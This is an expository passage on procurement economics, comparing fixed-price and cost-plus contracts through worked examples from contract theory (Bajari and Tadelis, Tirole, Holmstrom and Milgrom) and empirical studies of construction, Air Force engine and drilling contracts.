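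Each additional percentage point of completeness avoids an expected loss of 0.4. The buyer keeps planning until the next point costs 0.4, which happens at τ = 40/T, or until the plans are complete.

| Complexity T | Best completeness under a fixed price | Cost of design | Expected loss from changes | Buyer's gain, fixed price | Buyer's gain, cost-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
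| 20 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The buyer does equally well under either contract when complexity is 20. At 30, a buyer with a fixed-price contract would still plan thoroughly enough to avoid any changes, but the plans would cost 15 and the fixed price saves only 10, so cost reimbursement is better. At 80, complete plans would cost 40, so a buyer with a fixed-price contract would plan only halfway and accept a 50% chance of a costly change.

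At the tie, the buyer's best choice jumps from complete plans and a fixed price to no plans and cost-plus. The two decisions reinforce each other because a fixed price makes planning more valuable and good plans make a fixed price safer. Complexity makes plans more expensive, which weakens the case for both. Bajari and Tadelis use this to explain why fixed prices go with simple, well-specified projects and cost-plus with complex ones.

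No real buyer starts a building without plans. If a change also destroys 10 in value under cost-plus, the buyer does some planning under either contract, and the tie moves up to a complexity of about 37, where the cost-plus buyer writes a little over a quarter of the instructions. Having more bidders also favors the fixed price. If extra competition lowers its cost from 100 to 95, the original tie moves from a complexity of 20 to 30.

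The example leaves out risk, which weakens the case for a fixed price. According to *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, high-powered contracts for major infrastructure carry a disproportionate risk premium even when nobody renegotiates them. In the example, a premium of 10 would cancel the fixed price's entire advantage, even for a project whose plans could never fail.

In the working-paper version, Bajari and Tadelis (1999) also conclude that cost-plus becomes more attractive when finishing early is more valuable, and that when a product is complex enough, the buyer does better to make it in-house than to buy it under any contract.

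### Why intermediate contracts are rare

Laffont and Tirole's theory favors contracts in which the two sides share costs, yet most private building contracts are either fixed-price or cost-plus. In the 1999 version of their paper, Bajari and Tadelis offer an explanation by deriving conditions under which one of these two simple types outperforms every other incentive contract.

The worked example can produce the same result. Suppose that, on a project with a complexity of 20, a contract with a power of 0.5 achieves three quarters of the cost saving, since the contractor makes the easiest savings first, and incurs half the loss from a change. The buyer's best response is still to write complete plans, for a gain of 150 − 102.5 − 10 = 37.5, compared with 40 under either simple contract. The gain is lower because the buyer pays for the full set of plans but gets only part of the saving they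 were meant to protect.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that half the power brings half the loss. If the loss grew with the square of the power, mild cost sharing would cause very little conflict, and a power of 0.2 would give the buyer about 42. So the argument explains the scarcity of intermediate contracts only if disputes become serious as soon as the contractor bears a modest share of the cost.

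Some contracts that appear to fall between fixed-price and cost-reimbursement are economically fixed-price. One example is cost-plus with a guaranteed maximum price, which is popular in construction. *On the Efficiency of Standard Form Contracts* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2003) cites a real estate attorney who said that the final bill normally reaches the maximum. The buyer then pays a fixed price, although the contract also produces cost records.

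### Contracts that plan for changes

Chakravarty and MacLeod think that Bajari and Tadelis overstate how much trouble changes cause under a fixed price. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, the contract specifies how the buyer pays but not how the parties will handle a change, and the buyer cannot observe what a change costs. By contrast, the standard forms of the American Institute of Architects, which are widely used in US construction, set out a procedure for changes and require the contractor to keep records of its costs.

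These clauses address hold-up. Once work has started, the contractor on site is usually the only practical supplier of a change, so it can demand far more than the change costs. *Construction Contracts* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2006) illustrates this with a homeowner who agrees to pay $5,000 to have a house painted bright pink. The price covers $1,000 for paint, $3,000 for labor, and the contractor's expected profit of $1,000. After the contractor has bought the paint, the homeowner discovers that local rules allow only light grey and that a pink house would bring a $10,000 fine. Without the fine, pink would have been worth $8,000 to the homeowner, and grey is worth $7,000.

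Painting the house grey requires another $1,000 of paint and leaves the two sides a total gain of $2,000. How they divide it depends on what would happen if they failed to agree. The table shows the case where they split the benefit of reaching an agreement equally.

| Rule | Homeowner and contractor if talks fail | Homeowner and contractor in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The court enforces the contract as written | −$7,000 and $1,000 | −$3,000 and $5,000 |
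| The homeowner may cancel and pay damages | −$2,000 and $1,000 | −$500 and $2,500 |
| The homeowner may order the change at cost | No agreement needed | $1,000 and $1,000 |

(For the first two rules, the paper prints smaller transfers to the contractor, which do not follow from its own figures.)

Under the first rule, the homeowner faces a pink house and a fine, so the contractor can collect $5,000 for a job that should have earned it $1,000. Under the standard form, the homeowner pays for the wasted paint and the contractor earns what it originally expected. The total is $2,000 in every row because the example assumes that bargaining always succeeds. In practice, hold-up can also destroy value, since talks may fail and buyers may plan too much in order to avoid them.

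For a substantial change, the contractor reports the cost, and the price rises by that amount if the buyer orders the change. The buyer knows what the change is worth, so it orders a change exactly when the value exceeds the cost. If the contractor asks for too much, the buyer can order the work anyway and settle the price later, and a contractor that refuses to do the work breaches the contract. A performance bond then pays for someone else to finish the job.

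The buyer pays nothing extra for minor changes. Chakravarty and MacLeod argue that this gives the buyer the right incentive to plan. Contractors can see how good the plans are before they bid, and they bid higher if they expect many small changes. The buyer therefore already pays for poor planning through the bids. If it also had to compensate the contractor for each small change, it would spend too much on design.

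American courts have generally upheld the buyer's authority. In a 1936 California case, a contractor stopped work because the owners would not pay for extras. The court held that the contractor should have finished the building and sued for the money. Subcontractors have more freedom. In 2004, a Massachusetts court sided with one that had refused to keep working on a school until it was paid for extra work.

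Buyers can also hold up contractors. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), the homeowner, Kent, refused to make the final payment of $3,483.46 because some of the pipes came from a different manufacturer than the contract specified. The pipes were just as good, and replacing them would have meant tearing up the walls. The court ordered Kent to pay. Chakravarty and MacLeod defend the ruling, arguing that contractors would otherwise raise their bids to cover the risk of such claims.

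These clauses in effect combine a fixed price for the planned work with cost-plus for the changes. In the worked example, if they cut the loss caused by a change from 40 to below 10, a fixed price would be better at every level of complexity. The disagreement with Bajari and Tadelis is therefore about how much of the loss remains when the contract has a good procedure for changes, which depends largely on whether the buyer can verify costs. A contractor doing both kinds of work on one site has a reason to record hours spent on the fixed-price part as hours spent on changes. Changes also disrupt the work, whoever has the right to order them. In practice some of the loss remains, since *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates adaptation costs on highway paving contracts at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid.

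According to *Contract Changes*, the US government, as a buyer, can order changes only within the general scope of a contract. For example, it could not add a boiler house to a contract for paving a parking lot.

### The cost of thinking ahead

*Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) shows that buyers may plan too much. In its model, the parties start from a standard design that they know may be flawed, but finding the flaw takes time, attention and lawyers' fees. Describing a better design gives it away, so nobody can charge for having thought of it.

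Suppose again that a project is worth 150 and costs 100, and that the two sides split every gain equally. There is a 20% chance that the standard design is flawed, which would reduce the project's value to 110. The contractor can correct the flaw after delivery at a cost of 10, which restores the lost 40.

If nobody checks the design, its expected value before any correction is 142, and the parties agree on a price of 121. If the design turns out to be flawed, they split the net gain of 30 from correcting it. The buyer then loses 25, of which 10 covers the correction and 15 is the contractor's share of the gain. On average, each side ends up with 24.

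Now suppose the buyer can pay 3 for a review that is certain to find any flaw before signing. The review has a 20% chance of saving the 10, so it is worth only 2 to the two sides together, and they would be better off without it. But the buyer also wants to avoid paying the contractor's 15. It would end up with 4 if it had a flawed design at a price of 121, and with 25 if it had the right design from the start. A 20% chance of gaining 21 is worth 4.2, so the buyer orders the review.

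The contractor can work this out. A buyer who reviews the design and still wants it has presumably found no flaw, so the contractor can't expect to profit from a later correction and asks for 125 instead of 121. The buyer is left with 22 after paying for the review, compared with 24 if both sides could have relied on there being no review. Skipping the review at the higher price would leave it with 20.

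The buyer can also plan too little. If correcting the design after delivery cost 36 instead of 10, the review would be worth 7.2 to both sides together but only 6.8 to the buyer, because the contractor would share the benefit of avoiding the correction. Tirole concludes more generally that buyers plan too much when late changes are cheap to make but the contractor can charge heavily for them, and too little when the changes themselves are expensive.

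This gives Chakravarty and MacLeod's clauses a further benefit, since a buyer who can order changes at cost has less reason to pay for protective planning. Long relationships may have a similar effect. In Tirole's model, parties who expect to keep dealing with each other write less complete contracts because they have less to fear from a later negotiation. So when a study finds loose contracts between old partners, the relationship may have led to the loose contracts rather than the reverse.

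### Auctions, negotiations and silent sellers

The form of payment also affects how the buyer chooses a contractor. A fixed-price contract is easy to auction because the bids are the prices. Under cost-plus, firms could bid only on the fee, and the firm with the lowest fee may not have the lowest total price. Suppose one firm would do the job for 100 but needs a fee of 12 because it has plenty of other work, while another would spend 115 and accept a fee of 8. The second firm wins the auction, and the buyer pays 123 instead of 112. Buyers therefore usually negotiate cost-plus contracts with a contractor picked for its reputation. Bajari and colleagues predict that contracts for complex projects will be negotiated more often, and they test this on building contracts from Northern California.

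Time and secrecy also affect this choice. An auction takes weeks of advertising and bid preparation, and every bidder sees the plans, which may reveal a new manufacturing process or an expansion into a new market that the buyer might prefer to keep secret.

Auctions also discourage contractors from pointing out mistakes. If one bidder spots a flaw in the plans that will lead to a change with a profit of $1 million, it can keep quiet, underbid everyone who missed the flaw, and recover the money after winning the job.

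In Herweg and Schmidt's model, the buyer has a workable design that some sellers know how to improve. Suppose this design is worth 150 to the buyer and costs every seller 100, while a better design is worth 200 and costs 110. The better design raises the total gain from 50 to 90. If the parties adopt it only after signing the contract, disruption and disputes use up 30 of the extra 40.

A seller that reveals the idea before an auction earns nothing from it, because the buyer will ask everyone to bid on the new design. If it stays silent, it can win the contract and then share the remaining 10 with the buyer. When only one seller knows about the improvement and bargains as an equal with the buyer, the buyer ends up with 55. If several sellers know, they bid away their expected profit and the buyer gets 60, but the 30 is still lost.

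A seller who negotiates alone with the buyer has no rivals, and it reveals the idea at once because both sides then share 90 instead of 60. But the buyer has given up competition, and with equal bargaining power it gets only 45. If it can secure three quarters of the gains, negotiation gives it 67.5 and the auction 57.5. If late changes wasted nothing, the auction would again be better for the buyer, giving it 80. Negotiation therefore suits buyers who bargain well and projects that have a lot of room for improvement and are expensive to change late. The buyer also has to pick a seller who has good ideas, because it would get only 37.5 from one who knows of no improvement.

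A seller in a negotiation also has more reason to look for improvements than a seller in an auction, because it can expect to keep a share of the gains. But an auction has more sellers, so it is more likely that at least one of them finds an improvement. Herweg and Schmidt find that negotiation produces more improvements when late changes are wasteful enough.

A buyer who can specify in advance what would make a design better can avoid the dilemma with a scoring auction, which ranks bids on design as well as price. Since 2004, the European Union has also allowed a "competitive dialogue" for complex projects, in which the buyer talks to each supplier in confidence before inviting bids. Herweg and Schmidt find that under some conditions this leads suppliers to reveal their ideas early, but under others they reveal no more than in an ordinary auction.

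Herweg and Schmidt are optimistic about negotiation over improvements, but Tirole's model suggests that sellers treat flaws differently. In the earlier example, a contractor who knows that the standard design is flawed would earn 25 by saying so. It would earn 36 by staying silent, 21 from a price that assumes the design is probably fine and 15 from the correction. Hiding a flaw raises the price, unlike hiding an improvement in Herweg and Schmidt's model, where the buyer has judged its own design correctly.

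A contractor may therefore share good ideas in a private conversation before signing, but not the problems it has noticed. Bajari and colleagues warn that, even after a negotiation, a contractor on a fixed price has strong incentives to conceal problems and profit from the changes. Under cost-plus, it gains much less from concealing them, because the buyer reimburses the cost of a change without paying a premium.

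## Theory of quality that the contract does not measure

An architect can specify the pipes and the paint, but not how carefully a plumber will seal a joint behind a wall. Poor work of this kind never leads to a change order, because the contract does not cover it. A contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by taking less care. Tirole warns that making a firm bear its own costs gives it a reason to skimp on quality, so buyers who use strong incentives have to monitor quality more closely.

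### Several tasks, only some of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker or contractor with several tasks. Paying for one task makes the contractor work harder at it but draws attention away from the others. The paper's leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking in favor of what the tests covered.

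Delays in home remodeling are common and disruptive, yet few remodeling contracts reward finishing on time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the contractor divides its time between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, courtesy and advice, which the homeowner can't. The contractor is willing to work a certain amount without a bonus and doesn't mind how it divides that time. The job is worthless unless the contractor spends some time on the things the homeowner can't measure.

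Even a small bonus for punctuality would lead this contractor to spend all its time on punctuality. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Without a bonus, the contractor divides its time as the homeowner asks. Commercial building contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial projects are more standardized, so buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline would lose its force.

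According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the best contract in this case is a fixed wage, meaning pay that does not vary with measured performance. When the measured task is cutting costs, the equivalent is a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, not a fixed-price contract.

### A worked example

In a milder case, the contractor does some of both tasks. Let x be its effort to cut costs, measured by the amount it saves, and let q be its effort on quality, which the buyer cannot measure. The contractor's private cost is

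(x² + q²)/2 + kxq − q

The first term means that each kind of effort gets harder as the contractor does more of it. A positive k in the second term makes the two kinds compete, because doing more of one makes the other harder. The last term represents the contractor's liking for good work. The buyer values the results at x + wq, where w is the value of a unit of quality effort.

In this example the buyer knows the contractor's type, so the contractor earns no information rent. The fixed sum in the contract divides the gains between the two sides, and the best power is the one that maximizes their total gain.

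Under a contract with power s, the contractor chooses its efforts so that

x + kq = s and q + kx = 1

which gives

x = (s − k)/(1 − k²) and q = (1 − ks)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither is negative. If the buyer raises the power slightly, each extra unit of saving is worth 1 and costs the contractor s in effort, for a net gain of 1 − s. But quality effort falls by k, which costs the buyer kw. The best power balances the two:

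s = 1 − kw

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula reduces to this one when the contractor is indifferent to risk. Risk aversion would lower the best power further.

The table shows the results for k = 0.5.

| Power s | Saving x | Quality effort q | Total gain if w = 0.6 | Total gain if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| 1 (fixed price) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.33 |

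If w is 0.6, the best power is 0.7. A fixed price produces the largest saving, but its total gain is smaller than that of cost-plus, which produces no saving. In this example, cost-plus beats a fixed price whenever w is above 0.5.

If w is 1, the best power is 0.5, and the contractor does not cut costs at all. Because it already puts in a quality effort of 1, each unit of saving would cost it at least 0.5, so a power of 0.5 or less has no effect. Cost-plus therefore does as well as any other contract.

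### Competing efforts and unpaid care

Under the formula, weaker incentives are better only if the two efforts compete. If k is zero, the best power is 1, because lowering it would reduce the saving without improving quality. If k is negative, each effort makes the other easier. Careful scheduling, for example, can both reduce waste and prevent mistakes. With k = −0.5 and w = 0.6, the best power would be 1.3, so the buyer would want to pay the contractor a bonus on top of everything it saves.

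The contractor must also have some motive for quality that does not depend on pay. Without one, it would put no effort into quality under any contract, and a low-powered contract would only make the job more expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that single-task models usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay. This assumption is harmless with one task, but with several it can change which contract is best.

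A contractor's weak liking for quality may not be enough to preserve it. If the last term in the contractor's cost were −0.4q instead of −q, a fixed price would give a total gain of 0.50 with no quality effort, compared with 0.49 at a power of 0.7, so the buyer would do better to give up on quality and take the savings.

The last term could stand for the value of a good reputation as well as for pride in good work. Pride is easier to imagine in a craftsman than in a large corporation answering to shareholders, but a corporation may care about its reputation just as much.

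### When the saving itself lowers quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a conflict between cost and quality that arises without either condition. In its model of a privately run prison, the contractor can save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards, which makes the prison less safe, and the contract is too vague to forbid this. The contractor keeps the whole saving and ignores the loss of safety, so it cuts too much even if it has plenty of time to work on both cost and quality.

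A public employee needs the government's approval to make a cost-saving change and receives only part of the benefit, so the employee has less reason than a private contractor to look for savings. The employee also has less reason to look for ways to improve quality, because a contractor can negotiate a higher price for improvements. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is generally cheaper but may be better or worse in quality. The case for keeping a service in-house is stronger when cost cutting does more damage to quality.

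They assume that nobody can verify the contractor's costs, which rules out cost sharing, so they compare forms of ownership instead. Where the buyer can audit costs, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) gives a formula for how much to weaken the contractor's incentives. The formula applies when the buyer pays for a measured result that differs from what it wants, much as a proxy objective in AI can differ from what people want.

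Suppose a contractor can reduce its costs by working more efficiently or by skimping. The two methods do not compete, and saving an amount a by either one takes effort worth a²/2. The audited accounts show the same saving in both cases, but skimping destroys h dollars of quality for each dollar saved. Gibbons's formula then gives

s = 1 − h/2

If skimping destroys 60 cents of quality per dollar saved, the best power is 0.7, and the buyer wants some skimping because it saves more than it destroys. If skimping destroys $1.20 of quality per dollar saved, the best power is 0.4, and a fixed price would leave the two sides worse off than cost-plus. The buyer then tolerates some skimping only because the contract can't reward efficiency without also rewarding skimping.

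Gibbons stresses that a measure is useful if paying for it leads to valuable actions, even if the measure does not correlate closely with the result the buyer wants. At Sears, mechanics earned commission on the profits from repairs that customers approved, and some of the mechanics misled customers into approving unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

Cutting costs does not always conflict with quality or safety. *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015) models a firm whose accidents could harm outsiders and whose spending on prevention the regulator can't observe. In this model, incentives to cut costs and to invest in safety are always compatible.

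### When sales reveal quality

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, apply their model of hidden costs to a regulated monopoly that chooses its quality. If a regulator can verify quality, it can write the required level into the contract. Quality that no court could check is harder to regulate, and the best power for the contract then depends on when customers discover that quality.

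Economists call a product an experience good if customers discover its quality only after buying it. A manager who cares mainly about this year's results can lower the quality of such a good without losing sales this year. The regulator then has only one tool, the rule for repaying costs, to encourage both low costs and high quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a regulator who cares a lot about the good's quality should choose weak incentives to cut costs.

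Customers can judge the quality of a search good before they buy it, so better quality brings more sales. The regulator can reward the firm for its sales and use the cost-sharing rule to encourage savings. A strong concern for quality then no longer automatically favors weak incentives, and may even favor stronger ones. If better trains attract more passengers, for example, a saving on each passenger's trip is worth more in total. According to *Provision of Quality*, concern for quality can push the best contract toward cost-plus if quality and quantity are substitutes, or toward a fixed price if they are complements.

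Most custom projects resemble experience goods. A government that orders one bridge has no sales figures on which to base a reward, and it may not discover poor workmanship for years. The argument for weak incentives therefore applies more directly to such a project than to a railway or telephone company that sells to the public.

### Inspection and warranties

A buyer that can measure even part of the quality has less need to weaken the incentive to save. In the worked example, suppose inspectors can assess the contractor's quality effort and the buyer pays v for each unit. The best power becomes

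s = 1 − k(w − v)

so only the unrewarded part of the value of quality lowers it. With k = 0.5 and w = 0.6, paying 0.3 per unit raises the best power from 0.7 to 0.85. Paying the full 0.6 raises it to 1. The saving stays at 0.27, but quality effort rises from 0.87 to 1.47 and the total gain from 1.13 to 1.31. Perfect inspection is therefore worth up to 0.18 to the two sides together. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's observation that factories paying workers by the piece often check the quality of the work carefully.

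Inspection has its own multitask problem, because the contractor may neglect whatever the inspectors don't check. Buyers can sometimes avoid this by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the harder-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker incentives. A buyer might likewise hire one firm at a fixed price for standard concrete work and another on a cost-plus contract for delicate restoration.

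A warranty relies on time, instead of an inspector, to reveal defects. If the contractor has to pay for later repairs, careless work costs it money even if nobody noticed the problem at delivery. A contractor that bears half the later loss from poor quality has roughly the same incentive as one that receives v = 0.3 in the example.

In their analysis of ownership, Holmstrom and Milgrom compare a worker who uses someone else's equipment with a contractor who owns the equipment and bears any loss in its value. The worker needs weak incentives to produce, because strong ones could lead to neglect of the equipment. The contractor needs strong incentives, because a contractor with weak ones might take too much care of the equipment and produce too little. Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned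 restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

A buyer that adds a full warranty should therefore also raise the power. If the contractor in the example bore the entire loss from poor quality but the power stayed at 0.7, it would stop cutting costs altogether.

Warranties also shift risk to the contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that making the contractor bear changes in an asset's value works best when the contractor is not very averse to risk and the value does not fluctuate much for reasons unrelated to the contractor's work. A roof may leak because of a bad storm or the owner's poor maintenance, and a contractor that has to pay for such leaks will charge more. A warranty is worth little if the contractor goes bankrupt before the defect appears.

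### Repeat business

Even when a buyer can't prove poor quality in court, it can refuse to hire the contractor again. Gibbons calls an informal agreement that rests on this kind of threat a relational contract. It can cover things that only the two parties observe, but it holds only while each side values its reputation more than what it would gain by breaking the agreement. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) note in *Seller Reputation* that reputation matters most when quality is hard to measure and to specify in a contract.

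Suppose a contractor earns a profit of 2 on each job and could save another 3 by skimping, which the buyer would discover only after paying. If it skimps, it loses all future work from this buyer. If each job has a 90% chance of leading to another, the contractor expects nine more jobs, worth 18 in profit, so it does the work properly. If the chance is 50%, it expects only one more job, worth 2, so it skimps. It would also skimp if the buyer had pushed the price so low that future jobs brought no profit. Some of the profit that buyers try to eliminate may therefore be giving contractors a reason to do good work.

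Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water in the Rome area, combined inspection with repeat business. In 2007 it began auditing contractors' work on its electricity grid against 136 safety and quality standards. It then announced that future auctions would give past audit scores a weight of 25% and price a weight of 75%. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) found that contractors met only 25% of the audited standards before the announcement. Compliance rose above 80% before the first auction under the new rule and eventually reached 90%.

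Contractors improved most on the standards that carried the most weight, as the multitask theory predicts. Blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, so the gains extended beyond the audit scores. Acea's water service, which the scheme did not cover, neither improved nor worsened.

The improvement cost Acea almost nothing. Andreyanov and colleagues estimate that the new auctions reduced the winning firms' profits by about 12%, even before counting what the firms had spent to meet the standards. The approach suits only buyers that award many similar contracts, so it would do little for a town building its first hospital. It can also put new firms at a disadvantage because they have no record. The laboratory experiment in *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) found that some past-performance rules do discourage new suppliers,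 but that a well-designed rule need not. At Acea, the objections came from existing contractors, whose opposition eventually led the company to drop the scheme.

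## Evidence from contract records

The theories predict which contracts buyers choose and what those contracts cost them. The choices are easier to check, because measuring a contract's effect on cost requires a researcher to estimate what the same project would have cost under a different contract, which no record shows.

### What private buyers choose

Bajari and colleagues tested the theory of complexity on private nonresidential building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. They bought the data from a firm that tells contractors about upcoming work. The firm estimated that it covered 85% to 90% of the market. About 4,100 of the roughly 25,600 projects in the data had private buyers, and the tests use at most 3,030 of these.

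| How the buyer chose a contractor | Private projects | Public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Bidding by invited firms | 37.2% | 0.2% |
| Bidding by prequalified firms | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Open bidding | 18.4% | 97.0% |

(The paper's introduction gives the private share of negotiation as 44%.)

Statutes require most public buyers to use open bidding, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of which method suits a project. Private buyers could choose their method, and fewer than one in five used open bidding.

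The data do not include the type of contract, so Bajari and colleagues had to infer it. According to industry sources, most negotiated contracts are cost-plus and practically all auctioned ones are fixed-price. The 43% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often private buyers chose cost-plus.

The researchers measured a project's complexity by its estimated value, its floor area, and the number of categories of work it involved, such as plumbing or electrical wiring. Buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project scored higher on these measures. The researchers estimated that a building with ten times the value and ten times the floor area of another had about twice the odds of negotiation, which would raise a 43% chance to 61%. In a smaller sample of 682 projects, each additional category of work raised the odds by about 10%.

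Bajari and Tadelis's model predicts this pattern, but other explanations could also produce it. One is that so few contractors can take on a huge project that an auction would attract little competition, although in the bidding records more valuable projects drew slightly more bids. Buyers might also negotiate because they fear that a low bidder will skimp on quality, as in the multitask theory. Bajari and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because a contractor on a fixed price must post a performance bond, and a bonding company has no reason to back a firm that skimps. However, the bond pays out only if the contractor fails to follow the plans, so it gives little protection for quality that the plans leave out.

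Buyers of complex buildings may also want a contractor's advice while the architect is still designing. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate this motive from the wish to avoid costly changes. They believe both are important, based on their conversations with people in the industry.

The technology boom of the late 1990s tested the prediction that auctions are less useful when few firms bid. Contractors became busier, and the average private job drew about one fewer bid in 1999 than in 1995–96. Over the same period, the share of private contracts that buyers negotiated rose from 40% to 48%, then returned to 40% in 2000–01. The paper also cites a fall in open bidding from 18% in 1995 to 10% in 1999, but the 1995 figure is based on only 11 projects.

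Bajari and colleagues conclude that public buyers lose efficiency by auctioning complex projects. They infer this from what private buyers do, since they had no data on final costs or delays. Open bidding, however, protects the public against favoritism. When California awarded the software company Oracle a contract worth $95 million to $126 million without bidding, newspaper articles suggested that the company had influenced the decision through political contributions and lobbying.

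### How often the plans fail

In the model, the case for cost-plus depends on how likely the plans are to need changing. Bajari and colleagues summarize six earlier studies of changes in construction. In one, changes added more than 5% to the contract price on about 22% of projects. In another, the figure was 57%, although changes lowered the price on a further 13%.

Defective plans and specifications accounted for 39% to 56% of changes in five of the studies, and for 11% in the sixth. Changes in project scope were also common, at 14% to 45% in the studies that listed them. Better drawings can prevent defects, but they help less when a buyer decides halfway through that it wants a larger building. So even a very careful planner may face a substantial chance of changes.

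Another survey asked buyers and contractors on 36 building projects about the effects of different contract terms. Respondents associated fixed prices with lower costs, less administration for the buyer, more effort on documentation, less flexibility and more adversarial relationships. They associated cost-plus contracts with faster completion and stronger incentives for quality. These answers fit both the theory of costly changes and the multitask theory, but they are opinions, not measurements.

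People already linked fixed prices with careful planning in the early nineteenth century. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* describes a debate in Britain, where the government wanted to spend more carefully after the wars with France. Supporters of fixed prices saw it as an advantage that an architect would have to work out every detail before anyone could agree on a price. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, this planning also costs money, and on a complex project it can cost more than the fixed price saves.

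### How the Air Force priced its engines

Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied how much the US Air Force and its suppliers left open when they signed contracts for aircraft engines. A more complete contract gives each side fewer chances to take advantage of the other later, but it takes more work to write.

*Relational Contract* (Reynolds, 1989), an earlier doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised, examined purchases of one type of engine from two manufacturers. Reynolds spent 81 days at an Air Force installation reading 13 contracts and about 1,500 modifications, which contained 44 separate engine purchases, or options to purchase, from 1970 to 1987.

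None of these contracts was cost-plus, so the thesis is about how firmly the parties fixed the price at the start. Reynolds ranked the pricing arrangements on a nine-point scale. The loosest was an incentive contract with successive targets, in which the parties set cost and profit targets and renegotiate them once they know more about production costs. A not-to-exceed price, which sets a ceiling and leaves the firm price to be negotiated later, was near the middle, and a firm fixed price was at the top.

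Reynolds expected the parties to leave the price more open when delivery was further away or the technology was less certain. Reynolds measured technological uncertainty by counting the engineering changes that the Air Force approved before the next purchase. Reynolds also expected the Air Force to fix the price more firmly with manufacturers that had a bad reputation, measured by the number of legal disputes decided over roughly the previous five years that involved the manufacturer, its parent company or the parent's other subsidiaries.

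All three predictions held in the main estimates, which adjust for the general trend over time. An extra year until delivery made the price about 0.3 points looser, and 100 more engineering changes made it about 1.2 points looser. Each additional dispute made it about 0.3 points tighter, or about four points across the full range of 1 to 15 disputes.

The effect of disputes appeared in every version of the analysis. The other two effects were less reliable, and neither could be distinguished from zero in one version that corrected for a statistical problem but left out the trend. The sample is also effectively smaller than 44 purchases, because 13 of them date from the first quarter of 1984.

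A second manufacturer entered the market at the same time. According to Reynolds, prices became firmer afterward because each manufacturer feared losing business to the other. The count of engineering changes also has a weakness, because it uses information from after the signing and so assumes that the Air Force could foresee how many changes an engine would need.

The first contract in the series, from 1970, had successive targets, and later purchases tended to have firmer prices. This trend fits the theory of costly changes, since surprises became less likely as the engine matured. But the Air Force was presumably also learning what the engine cost to make, and in Laffont and Tirole's theory, a buyer that knows more about the contractor's costs should choose stronger incentives. The trend therefore fits their theory too. The effect of disputes is harder to explain by hidden costs alone,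 and it fits the idea that buyers leave fewer terms open when they expect trouble.

Crocker and Reynolds concluded that the parties chose how complete to make these contracts in a way that limited the total costs of dealing with each other. If so, the loose early contracts were at least partly deliberate.

### Trust and repeated dealings

The engine results suggest that distrust leads to firmer prices. Familiarity has the opposite effect in offshore drilling, where *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice* found that oil and gas companies were less likely to choose a fixed price for a well when they dealt with the same driller more often. The usual alternative is a day rate, under which the company pays for each day it uses the rig.

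Repeated dealings could have favored either contract. A driller that hopes for more work has a reason not to waste time even when it earns a day rate, but old partners may also find it easier to write and adjust a fixed-price contract. Suppose slow work under a day rate would cost the company 10, while negotiating and adjusting a fixed price would cost it 8. The company then chooses the fixed price. If repeated dealings reduce these costs to 4 and 6, it switches to the day rate. If they reduce them to 8 and 2, it keeps the fixed price.

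The drilling records fit the first case, in which the prospect of future work partly substitutes for the incentive of a fixed price. This agrees with the theory of relational contracts, and it means that regular partners may have fairly strong incentives even under a low-powered contract. The Californian building data don't allow a similar test, because the same buyer and contractor rarely worked together twice.

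Even without repeated dealings, a contractor's reputation may matter. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied 230 customized software projects by 125 Indian firms. They found that both the original contract and the outcome of later renegotiation varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. According to Bajari and colleagues, the more reputable firms were more likely to have cost-plus contracts.

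The result for renegotiation matters because the written contract may not determine who ends up paying for an overrun. If a buyer agrees to cover half of an overrun on a fixed-price contract, the contractor bears only half the extra cost. A study that classified the project by its written contract would then overstate the contractor's incentive to control costs.

Contractors with negotiated contracts in California were also more experienced. Compared with open bidding, the odds that the chosen contractor had already appeared in the data were about two and a half times as high when the buyer invited bids, and almost eight times as high when it negotiated. Bajari and colleagues think that complexity explains this, since a complex project needs both a flexible contract and an experienced firm. Banerjee and Duflo think that reputation itself influences the contract, so a client might offer cost-plus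 to an established firm but insist on a fixed price from a new one, even for the same software.

Both explanations may be right. When Bajari and colleagues accounted for the contractor's characteristics, the project's complexity still helped predict the buyer's choice. They could not isolate the effect of reputation with their data.

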